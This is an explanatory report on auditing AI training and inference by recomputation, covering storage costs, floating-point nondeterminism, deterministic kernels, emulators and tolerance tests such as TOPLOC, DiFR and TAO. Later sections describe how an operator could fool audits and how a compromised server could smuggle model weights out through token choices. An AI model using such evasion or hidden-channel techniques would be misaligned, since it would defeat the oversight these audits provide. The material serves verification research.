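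### The cost of keeping checkpoints

Hashes take up almost no space. A million of them at 32 bytes each come to 32 megabytes. The checkpoints themselves are another matter.

In BF16, each parameter takes two bytes, so one copy of the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 gigabytes. Saving the weights after each of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. But an auditor can't restart training from the weights alone. The widely used Adam family of optimizers keeps two running averages for every parameter, and Donaghy and colleagues store each average in a 32-bit format. That adds eight bytes per parameter:

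405 × 10^9 × (2 + 4 + 4) bytes ≈ 4.05 terabytes

Saving a full checkpoint at the start of each of 10,000 segments takes about 40 petabytes of storage. Saving one after every step of a million-step run would take a hundred times as much.

An operator doesn't have to store every segment if the audit takes place during training. In *SciCheck*, the operator deletes the segments that aren't picked in a random draw. The draw takes place after each full pass through the data, which wouldn't help with many language models, because they are trained on most of their data only once. (Donaghy and colleagues trained their model for less than one full pass.) A daily draw would work better. In the earlier example of a 68-day run, the operator would produce about 147 segments a day and need about 600 terabytes to store them, plus space for segments the auditor hasn't checked yet.

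The operator could also save fewer checkpoints and rebuild the others when asked, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests. Saving only one in ten would cut storage from 40 petabytes to four. To rebuild a missing checkpoint, the operator would have to repeat up to 900 steps, which would take its whole cluster about an hour and a half. The rebuilt state must also be identical to the original in every bit, or its hash won't match the committed one. For layers whose results don't repeat exactly, the operator still saves the state at every boundary under this scheme.

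### Rerun everything, a sample, or only what someone disputes

The table compares the three approaches for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with about a million steps split into 10,000 segments. It assumes the auditor's cluster is as large as the operator's, with 16,384 H100s.

| | Full rerun | Random sample of 300 segments | Rerun only after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | none, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP if someone objects |
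| Time | 68 days | 2 days | none, or 68 days and a short search |
| What the auditor sees | all the data and the model | 3% of the data and 300 states of the model | nothing, or everything if someone objects |
| Chance of finding one false segment | close to 100% | 3% | close to 100%, but only if someone objects |

An auditor with a cluster that size would be a major AI developer itself. With 1,024 H100s, a full rerun would take about three years, while rerunning only the sample would take about a month. The sampled segments don't depend on one another, so the auditor could start on them while the operator was still training.

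Checking only after a dispute takes the least computation when nobody objects, which makes it attractive for commercial services. It suits regulators poorly because a regulator looking for hidden compute may have no reason for suspicion, whereas the client in the verification game has the model and can notice that it behaves strangely. Rival states also have no judge with authority over them, although each could run the one disputed step on its own computers.

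Sampling protects most of the training data but does little to protect the model, because a single checkpoint from late in the run is very nearly the finished model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* acknowledges that its scheme works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights. With any other auditor, the rerun has to happen somewhere the weights can't leave, such as Cankaya's evaluation room or a trusted execution environment.

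### What researchers have managed so far

The largest demonstration of auditable training from start to finish is probably Open-1B, a model by Donaghy and colleagues that Gensyn released in September 2026. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about four weeks. By the 6ND formula, training took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

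The cluster hashed its state after each of the 80,957 steps, and Gensyn published a full checkpoint for every hundredth step, along with the data and code. To check a step, an auditor's computer works through the 48 chips' shares of the batch one at a time. It adds up the corrections in the same order as the cluster, updates the weights, and compares hashes. An ordinary computer, such as a Mac or a PC with a consumer graphics card, can do this.

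A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need about 22 minutes to repeat it. Checking the step just before a published checkpoint would take that chip about a day and a half, because the auditor has to start at the previous checkpoint and work through a hundred steps. Repeating the whole run on one chip would take more than three years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each until they have covered the whole run, but don't report how many steps outsiders have checked so far. The method did get one unplanned test when engineering problems forced them to restart the run from saved checkpoints, and they used the hashes of the repeated steps to validate the restarts.

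This precision made training about five times slower than with ordinary software, mainly because the arithmetic had to give the same results on every type of chip. Hashing added about six seconds to each step.

Liu and Sharma's method adds much less overhead. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. A program that runs alongside the training software records every update, including hashes of the data and of the optimizer's state. For the weights, it keeps a hash of a "sketch", a much smaller set of numbers made by combining the weights in fixed proportions. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights always changes the sketch. A cheater therefore has to alter many weights to avoid changing the sketch, which makes the cheating easier to catch when the program repeats randomly chosen steps.

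But this program runs on the operator's own machine, and the fast version relies for its security on scrambled code that the operator supposedly can't alter or copy. That may be good enough for researchers who want to trust each other's papers, the use Liu and Sharma had in mind, but it would do little to stop a government.

Work on recomputation for international agreements has focused mostly on finished models. Amodo, the engineering company that tested memory wipes, is building a pilot with network taps and a rack of H200s. Tom Milton, who runs the company, says in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the pilot is for verifying inference, so it won't show whether the same equipment could check a training run. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification, though he acknowledges that his company would benefit from more funding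 for the field.

Amodo also publishes a progress report on these technologies. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the report finds that the algorithms have advanced a lot but most other parts of a working system have not. Security for the servers that would repeat the work is behind schedule, and nobody has begun organised attacks to test recomputation. Lucid, a startup, plans to have outside experts attack its verification system on two servers with 16 H100s in total, and wants to add prototypes for recomputation.

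### From a confirmed run to a compute total

An auditor who repeats a segment also learns how much arithmetic it takes. In the example, each 100-step segment takes 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If all 300 sampled segments pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the run is false, and can count at least 3.76 × 10^25 of the declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as confirmed.

The calculation confirms that the work took place, but not when or where. An operator could present an old run as a new one and meanwhile use the chips for something else. The auditor could make this much harder by choosing the random seed when the operator declares the run, and by requiring new commitments every day. The seed determines the order of the data, so an old run's checkpoints wouldn't match.

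Recomputation also can't show that the chips did nothing else. It can help narrow down how much computing is unaccounted for, because an auditor who repeats a segment on the same kind and number of chips learns how long it should take, and no longer has to guess whether utilisation was 40% or 50%. The timing is less informative on a smaller cluster, where the chips spend less time waiting for one another. The operator might also have faster software that produces the same results and not show it to the auditor.

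Open-1B shows how much chip time an honest operator can leave unexplained. An auditor who assumed that its 48 chips were running ordinary training software would conclude that four fifths of their time was missing. Even an auditor who knew about the slower software could attribute only 27.8 of the run's 29.5 days to training. Failures and engineering problems took up the other 1.7 days, or nearly 6% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would allow an operator to leave unexplained.

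## Why do honest reruns disagree, and can the difference be removed?

An auditor who repeats a segment of training on a different type of chip will usually get slightly different weights, even if the operator did exactly what it declared. These differences are enough to make an honest operator fail a check that compares hashes.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store fractions in a fixed number of bits, which leaves gaps between the numbers they can represent. In FP16, a 16-bit format, the gaps are small near zero but reach 32 near 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. Badash and colleagues show what this does to a sum of three numbers:

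- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, −65,504 + 1 should equal −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. Grouping can therefore change the result of floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, which is associative.

A model's arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication, in which every number in the result is a long sum of products. Chips get much of their speed by splitting such sums into parts, adding up the parts at the same time and then combining them. There are many ways to split a sum, and each can round differently. Badash and colleagues ran one short sum on two Nvidia chips:

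65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. An A100 gave 0.0020, but an L40S lost both small products and gave 0. The cause may be the software rather than the chips. The same research found that the two chips' generations add products in the same way, and under its model of that process, an A100 would also give 0 if it added all four products together.

### Four sources of variation

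Software is one source of disagreement between reruns. For each operation, a library picks one of many small programs called kernels, and different kernels add numbers in different orders. A software upgrade can therefore change the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that moving from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to version 12 changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them.

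A few kernels use atomic additions, in which many parallel threads each add their part to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order depends on things like memory delays and the chip's temperature, so the same chip can give two different results for the same input. This was the only truly random cause that Cankaya found. When the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work stayed the same, models from Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and others gave identical bits on every run, except for some compressed models whose kernels used atomic additions.

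Batching can also make reruns disagree. A server usually processes several requests together, and when the number of requests changes, the library may choose a different kernel or split the sums differently. The same question can then get a slightly different answer on a busy server than on a quiet one. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a post from the company Thinking Machines Lab that calls this the main reason nearly all language model services give varying results. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests affected the results, but their contents did not. Training avoids most of this problem because the operator sets the batch size in advance, but an auditor who reruns a step on fewer chips has to keep the original grouping.

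Dividing the work between chips differently can also change the result. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large matrix multiplication. Each chip adds up its own part of a sum, and the chips then add their partial sums together, so eight chips group the numbers differently from four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes this as the last obstacle to fully deterministic inference, and removes it by keeping the same order of addition for any number of chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers of the model, so the chips only pass finished results along. It made no difference when Cankaya spread a model over one, two and four A100s.

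Finally, chips of different designs do arithmetic differently. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, add products in an order that software cannot change. According to Badash and colleagues, an A100 adds eight products to its running total and then the next eight, while an H100 adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit of precision. Chips also use different approximations for functions such as exponentials and square roots.

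Two chips of the same model should still give identical results. In Cankaya's tests, different A100s matched each other, and an H100 matched the newer H200, which has more memory but the same kind of tensor core. An A100 and an A40 did not match, even though Nvidia sells both as Ampere-generation chips. An auditor therefore can't assume that two chips from the same generation will match.

### Why small differences grow

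If one rounding changes a weight slightly, the next training step calculates slightly different corrections, which change more weights, and so on.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, compares training runs of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, and GPT-2, a small language model, on three types of GPU. All runs used the same software version and random seed, with the software's deterministic settings turned on. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on.

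The finished models had similar overall accuracy but could make very different predictions about particular inputs. The drift was still smaller than the change caused by training on the same data in a different order. Restarting from the operator's checkpoint stops drift from building up over the whole run, but it can still build up within the segment being rerun.

### Fixing the order of addition

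The most direct remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operators. When RepOps multiplies two matrices, it calculates many entries of the result at the same time, because they don't affect one another, but it adds the products for each entry one after another in a fixed order. Any chip that follows the same standard for floating-point arithmetic then rounds at the same points and gets the same bits.

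How much RepOps slows training depends on the chip and the model. On an A100, it made training a Llama model with about a billion parameters 67% slower. On a T4, an older chip with less memory, the slowdown was 374%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger A100 took 126% longer. All these tests used 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, so they didn't cover the problem of adding results from many chips.

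Open-1B, the auditable model from the previous section, needed several more fixes, which Donaghy and colleagues describe:

- A chip can multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once, or in two, which rounds twice. RepOps always uses two.
- Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. RepOps turns them into zero everywhere.
- Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the type of chip doesn't matter.

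The result covers Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. But the fivefold figure in the previous section somewhat understates how much the method slows training. On a single server, reproducible training in a 16-bit format was 12.2 times slower than ordinary training. Switching most of the arithmetic to an 8-bit format reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times. On six servers, it fell to about five times because the cluster's slow network slowed ordinary training proportionally more. At a fivefold slowdown, the 68-day run from the earlier example would take 340 days.

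An operator pays much less if its results only have to match on the same type of chip. Donaghy and colleagues call this determinism, and reserve "reproducibility" for results that match across different chips. With determinism, each type of chip can add in whatever order is fastest for it, as long as the order never changes. Peigné - Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, with and without deterministic kernels:

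| Length of text | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time went into the backward pass of attention, and the slowdown grew with the length of the text. The last row is the closest match for the main training of Llama 3.1 405B. A slowdown of 8.2% would add five to six days to the 68-day run. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, but its improved scheduling made attention's backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as an existing deterministic version.

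These measurements don't include tensor parallelism, which large training runs commonly use within each server and which requires the chips to add partial sums together in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's fast method for adding these sums stopped giving repeatable results when the data exceeded 128 megabytes. Two other settings gave repeatable results but reduced the speed of the connection between chips by 64% and 89%. They estimate that the faster of the two could make each training step take 6–10% longer, although the chips might avoid much of this delay by calculating while they communicate. They propose a custom program that adds the sums from a server's eight chips in a fixed order, which they expect to remove most of the slowdown.

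Some developers already accept the overhead of determinism for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels for training and inference. DeepSeek uses them to find bugs and to keep results consistent between stages of training, and describes the overhead as minimal. Its kernels are also batch-invariant, meaning that the result for each token stays the same however many others the chip processes with it. According to *DASH*, deterministic training is becoming standard in the industry. If so, auditors may be able to use a feature that developers would have built anyway.

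The overhead of making inference results consistent has varied a lot. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for one popular program that used batch-invariant kernels. Later work has targeted narrower causes of inconsistency. *Detent* (2026) stops the batch size from influencing which kernel the software chooses, and aims for nearly normal speed. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) replaced atomic additions in LoRA adapters (small add-ons that adapt a model to a task), which increased response time by only 1.0–2.6%.

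### Recording the rounding

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh let the chips add numbers in different orders, then tried to remove the resulting differences. In their method, the operator and the auditor both calculate in a 64-bit format and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between chips start in the last few bits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding can remove a small difference between the operator's result and the auditor's, but it can also enlarge it. For example, if the operator's chip calculates 7.0001 and the auditor's calculates 6.9998, both round to the whole number 7 and the difference disappears. But 7.4999 rounds to 7 and 7.5001 rounds to 8, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes 1.

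The operator therefore logs which way it rounds each value. If it gets 7.4999, it rounds to 7 and records "down". If the auditor gets 7.5001 for the same value, it follows the log and also rounds to 7, instead of rounding up to 8.

But the auditor shouldn't copy every rounding direction. If the operator rounds 7.0001 down to 7, an auditor who copies that direction for 6.9998 gets 6. So the operator records a direction only if the number is further than a threshold, τ, from its rounded value, and otherwise records "ignore". With τ = 0.25, the operator records directions for numbers between 7.25 and 7.75, and with τ = 0.4, only for those between 7.4 and 7.6. The higher threshold makes the log easier to compress, but is safe only if the two chips' results differ by less than 0.1. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a suitable threshold for each kind of layer by comparing results from different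 GPUs.

The experiments covered every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti). One task trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch, and the other fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on Shakespeare. In both, the operator's and the auditor's weights matched in every bit. With rounding but no log, the weights still drifted apart. Training with the prototype took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal for the operator and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

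Storage is the biggest obstacle to using this on a large model. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. After further compression, the log still took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. A GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so its log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for the 15.6 trillion training tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would fill more than 600 petabytes, about fifteen times as much as the 10,000 full checkpoints in the previous section. The real figure would probably be higher, because a larger model has more layer outputs to round for each token.

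Almost all of this storage is wasted. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, out of roughly 90 million entries for GPT-2 and 450 million for ResNet-50. Keeping fewer bits when rounding could reduce the corrections to zero in these tests, but this isn't guaranteed for other models or chips. Arun and colleagues similarly criticize the method for assuming, without any guarantee, that differences between chips always stay within the extra bits.

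A dishonest operator could also write false directions into the log. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* argues that this gives the operator little power, because the auditor follows the log only when its own result is close to a rounding boundary. The operator could choose among slightly different models that all come from the declared data, but could not plant a backdoor of its own design. The paper leaves a full analysis of this attack to future work.

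### Reproducing the original chip's arithmetic

The remaining approach leaves the operator's calculations unchanged. The auditor works out exactly how the operator's chip rounds and adds numbers, then imitates that behavior in software.

Nvidia doesn't publish all these details, so Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, a set of tests that reveal them. The tests determine the order in which a tensor core adds numbers, how many bits it keeps, how it rounds, when it converts intermediate results to a standard form, and how it treats numbers very close to zero.

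To find the order, the researchers made some of the products in a sum very large, with positive and negative values that cancelled out, and made the rest very small. If the chip adds the large products first, they cancel and leave the small ones intact. If it adds a small product before the large ones have cancelled, the small one is lost, just as the 1 was beside 65,504. By trying every possible combination, they could work out how the chip grouped the products.

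A similar test measured precision by adding 1, −1 and an ever smaller third number. On chips of the A100's generation, the third number still appeared in the result down to 2^−24. These chips cut off any bits they couldn't keep instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The researchers used these results to write simulators that run on an ordinary processor. The simulators matched the real chips bit for bit in 100,000 multiplications of random 16 × 16 matrices, and also reproduced much larger multiplications. They cover three Nvidia generations (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper), but only matrix multiplication. The researchers have not yet built them into a complete model.

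The simulators are also slow. An Apple M4 Pro processor took about 48 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the way an H100 does, or roughly 2.9 billion operations per second. At that speed, one step of the example run, at 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, would take more than 400 years. Speed matters less when the verification game has narrowed a dispute to a single matrix multiplication, which a judge could check in minutes. The simulators are not optimised, and a GPU version should be much faster.

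Cankaya extended the approach from single multiplications to a whole language model answering a request, which required emulating more than the tensor cores. To reproduce the chip's exponential function, the emulator uses a 4-gigabyte table of the result for every possible 32-bit input. It also combines partial sums in the same order as each kernel, using a catalogue of the kernels that Nvidia's library chooses for different matrix sizes.

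On an A100, the emulator reproduced a complete pass through Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for short inputs. It also matched attention blocks on the A100 and feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer, on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. The only mismatch was for short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's library sometimes used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't cover. With a 100-token input, 37.9% of the emulator's values for one operation were wrong.

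An auditor can't imitate a calculation without knowing how the operator set it up. Cankaya lists five things the operator must record:

1. the exact type of chip;
2. the model's weights, in the number format the operator actually used;
3. how the operator divided the work among chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer;
4. the versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels;
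5. the number of requests in the batch at every pass through the model.

Most of this stays the same from one request to the next. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number per pass. If the server mixes requests at different stages, the operator must also record their stages and lengths. An auditor with the same type of chip can then rerun the work without an emulator.

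It is uncertain how much computing power an auditor without such chips would need for emulation. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day, for a model with 100 billion active parameters, would need about three large server processors running at normal speed, and at least ten times as many under emulation. The same work would occupy more than 15,000 Apple M4 Pros at the speed of Hawkeye's unoptimised simulators. The server processors are much more powerful than M4 Pros, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

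Neither Hawkeye nor the emulator has reproduced a training step. Training adds the backward pass and the exchange of corrections between chips. Both may use atomic additions, which happen in a random order that an auditor can't predict. An operator that wants its training checked this way therefore also has to use deterministic kernels.

### What each remedy asks of the two sides

| Remedy | Operator | Auditor | Chips covered | Largest test |
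|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels | trains 1.6–8.2% slower in one test, more with tensor parallelism | needs the same type of chip and the same software | each type of chip separately | DeepSeek-V4, for its developer's own use |
| Reproducible operators | trains about 5 to 12 times slower | can use any supported chip, but runs the same slow software | Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | full training of a 1.61-billion-parameter model |
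| Rounding log | takes 1.2–1.4 times as long and stores a huge log | takes 1.3–1.7 times as long and needs the log | three older Nvidia GPUs | fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter model |
| Emulation | records its configuration and avoids atomic additions | runs a very slow emulator | several Nvidia GPUs | one pass through a 4-billion-parameter model, no training |

Nobody has yet publicly shown an outsider exactly repeating a segment of a frontier training run. Deterministic kernels are the closest to making this possible, because a developer has already used them at that scale. But the auditor would need the operator's type of chip, which an auditor in another country may be unable to buy or unwilling to trust. Reproducible operators let the auditor choose its own chips, but they slow training fivefold, which few frontier developers would accept.

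An auditor with the right chips may still have far fewer than the operator. If the operator trained on 16,384 H100s and the auditor has 1,024, the auditor has to add up the corrections in the same order as the larger cluster. Open-1B shows that one computer can do this for 48 chips. Nvidia's systems can also do some of the adding in the switches that connect the chips, in which case the auditor would need to match the switches' arithmetic too.

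Removing every difference also has a drawback, because some differences are useful evidence. Suppose an operator declares a batch of eight requests but secretly processes a ninth alongside them. With ordinary kernels, the extra request can slightly change the other eight results, so an exact rerun with a batch of eight may fail to match. With batch-invariant kernels like DeepSeek's, the eight results would be the same with or without the ninth request. Cankaya therefore suggests that rules could require operators to use kernels whose results depend on the batch size.

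## How much difference can an auditor tolerate?

An auditor that can't get a bitwise match has to decide how large a difference to accept. A tighter tolerance reduces missed violations, where altered work passes the check, but increases false alarms, where operators that did exactly what they declared fail it. To reduce both kinds of error, the auditor needs a better test or more evidence.

Auditors make many checks, so even a tiny error rate matters. If honest work fails a check 0.1% of the time, the sampling formula used in compute accounting gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 checks. An auditor that treated any failure as proof of cheating would therefore accuse almost every honest operator. The same number of checks would also have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if an operator had falsified 0.1% of its records.

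The auditor could count failures instead. In 3,000 checks, an honest operator would fail three on average, and an operator with 0.1% false records would fail about six. If the auditor accused only operators with eight or more failures, it would accuse about 1% of the honest ones but catch only 26% of the cheats. With 30,000 checks, it could catch about 98% of the cheats and still accuse only about 1% of honest operators. But it would need to know the honest failure rate precisely, because an honest operator with a failure rate of 0.2% would fail as often as a cheat.

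### Error or cheating?

Repeating the failed checks takes much less work, because the auditor has to repeat only a handful. If failures are random and independent, honest work fails the same check twice in a row only once in a million times. The chance of a false alarm in 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 0.3%, while a false record keeps failing.

Some honest failures also repeat. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit during the operator's original run, every correct rerun will disagree with the record. The same happens if the two sides' chips always round differently. If half of the honest failures repeat in this way, the auditor still has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm after repeating the checks.

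The auditor then has to investigate. It could first rerun the work on the operator's type of chip, to rule out a rounding difference. It could also check more records from the same machines and the same week. If a tenth of that week's records are false, 50 more checks have a 99% chance of finding another false one. If the operator is honest, the chance of another failure in those 50 checks is 5%.

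Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on such a procedure in advance. Cankaya warns that the checks lose much of their power to deter if operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every software bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The working paper calls for tests to find the typical causes of false alarms before anyone relies on the system. It doesn't specify the procedure, but it includes a question for readers about what AI could borrow from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

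An auditor can respond to some failed checks without reaching a verdict. In compute accounting, for example, the auditor could count a failed segment of training as unconfirmed. Three failures in 3,000 segments would then add only 0.1% of the training compute to the amount the operator can't account for.

### Comparing the largest numbers

Researchers have tested tolerances mainly on finished models. When a customer pays a company to run a particular model, the company could save money by secretly running a smaller or more heavily compressed one.

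*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares some of the numbers inside the model. For each token, the model's last layer produces a long list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The operator records the 128 largest, which rounding affects least, once for the prompt and then once for every 32 tokens of the answer. In one test, two honest calculations agreed on the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size, for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

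To save space, the operator stores the coefficients of a polynomial whose curve passes through all 128 points, instead of storing each value with its position. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full lists would need.

The auditor runs the declared model on the prompt and answer together, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time, as the operator had to. The auditor then compares its own largest values with the recorded ones. In the usual 16-bit format, the answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents match, the remaining digits differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 127.

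The hardware tests covered every pairing of three setups: one A100, one RTX 4090 (a consumer graphics card) and two RTX 4090s.

| What the operator ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Declared model, on any of the three setups | at most 20 |
| Declared model, with different attention software | at most 28 |
| **Tolerance** | **38** |
| Declared model, secretly told to praise tacos | at least 67 |
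| Declared model, secretly told to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Declared model, secretly told to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

There were no false alarms and no missed violations. However, Ong and colleagues chose the tolerances after analysing these same honest runs, which makes the lack of false alarms weaker evidence. Each hardware pairing also covered only 1,200 answers, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, which is above the rate in the earlier example. The wide gap in the table suggests that the true rate is lower.

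The gap was much narrower when the operator used an 8-bit number format instead of a 16-bit one. Ong and colleagues think the method might separate the two reliably only if the operator and auditor use the same hardware and attention software. This limitation is a problem for compute accounting. An H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so an operator that passed off 8-bit work as 16-bit could in principle free up to half its chip time.

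The method also can't show which model wrote the answer. An operator could have a small model write it, then run the declared model over the finished text once to produce the right record. Customers could also cheat by searching for unusual prompts that make an honest operator fail the check.

### Comparing the choice of words

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks how the model chose each token. A model scores every possible next token. Common software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed can add the same numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

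When two tokens don't match, the auditor looks at the gap between their totals. Suppose the operator's answer has "large" where the auditor would have picked "big". If the auditor's totals are 9.02 for "big" and 9.01 for "large", rounding could easily explain the mismatch. If the total for "large" is only 6.50, rounding probably can't explain it. The auditor limits the effect of extreme gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

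The auditor's reference was one H200. The honest alternatives were four H200s, one A100, four A100s, and one H200 with different software for running the model. The researchers then tried four substitutions:

- compressing the model to 4-bit numbers;
- storing the intermediate results that the model reuses for later tokens in an 8-bit format;
- using the wrong random seed;
- raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are, from 1.0 to 1.1.

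On two models with 8 billion parameters, the method detected all four violations almost perfectly with at most a few thousand tokens. Detecting the 4-bit model or the wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, while detecting the 8-bit storage took 1,000 to 5,000. These results allow a false alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 30 in 3,000 checks. To get fewer, an auditor would have to collect more tokens for each check or accept more missed violations.

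A third model, with 30 billion parameters, was harder to check. The method could reliably detect the higher temperature when both sides used the same setup, but not when the auditor's tolerance had to cover both A100s and H200s. The alternative software was a bigger problem, because its honest results differed from the reference by about as much as the 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of the accepted range for their main analysis. This made the test more sensitive, but an honest operator using the software could have failed, so choosing a tolerance also means choosing which honest setups to accept.

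Another version compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. For the 30-billion-parameter model, detecting the 8-bit storage with very high accuracy required 0.28 bytes of evidence per token when the operator and auditor both used H200s. When the operator used an A100 instead, it required 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much.

### A tolerance for every operation

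*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication, and calculates it in two ways.

The first uses the rules of floating-point arithmetic to find the largest error that rounding could cause. When a chip adds n numbers in sequence, the error is at most about n × u times the sum of their sizes, where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding (about 6 × 10^−8 in a 32-bit format). For 4,096 numbers, this limit is about 0.024% of that sum. It assumes every rounding error pushes the result in the same direction. If the errors are random, most cancel out, and a limit of 4 × √n × u times that sum, which is 16 times tighter for 4,096 numbers, holds at least 99.93% of the time.

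The second way is to measure the differences between real chips. The researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100, recorded the largest differences for every operation, and tripled them to leave a margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits.

The researchers then attacked their own method, using their knowledge of the tolerances to make tiny changes to the results of many operations and trying to change the model's answer without exceeding any tolerance. Against Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded up to 12.6% of the time under the worst-case limits and up to 2.4% under the limits for random errors. It never succeeded under the measured tolerances, even when the researchers loosened them threefold. The measured tolerances also produced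 no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

To settle a dispute, Yao and colleagues adapt a verification game that others have used to find the first step where two training runs differ. The operator divides the model's calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose result falls outside the measured tolerance. They repeat this process on the chosen part until only one operation is left. If the operator's result for that operation is outside the calculated limit, rounding can't explain it and the operator loses. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the operator's result is within the measured tolerance. For Qwen3-8B, the search took 13 rounds, and the challenger did no more computation than it takes to run the model once.

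The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, but large models commonly run in 16-bit or smaller formats, which round much more coarsely. Each new chip type or software version might also need new measurements. Without them, honest operators could fail the audit.

### Turning the leftover into a bound

A tolerance also limits how much information an operator can hide in a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who controls a company's server and tries to smuggle out the model's weights in its answers. The paper's calculation applies equally to an operator hiding the results of undeclared work.

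For each token in an answer, the auditor works out which tokens it would have accepted. If it would have accepted k tokens, the operator's choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits of a hidden message, so one acceptable token allows no bits, two allow one bit and eight allow three. Adding up these limits gives the most that the whole answer can hide, whatever code the operator uses.

In the tests, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice. With two choices for each of those tokens, an operator could send an average of 0.02 bits per token. If the operator could freely choose any token from a vocabulary of 131,072, it could send 17 bits per token.

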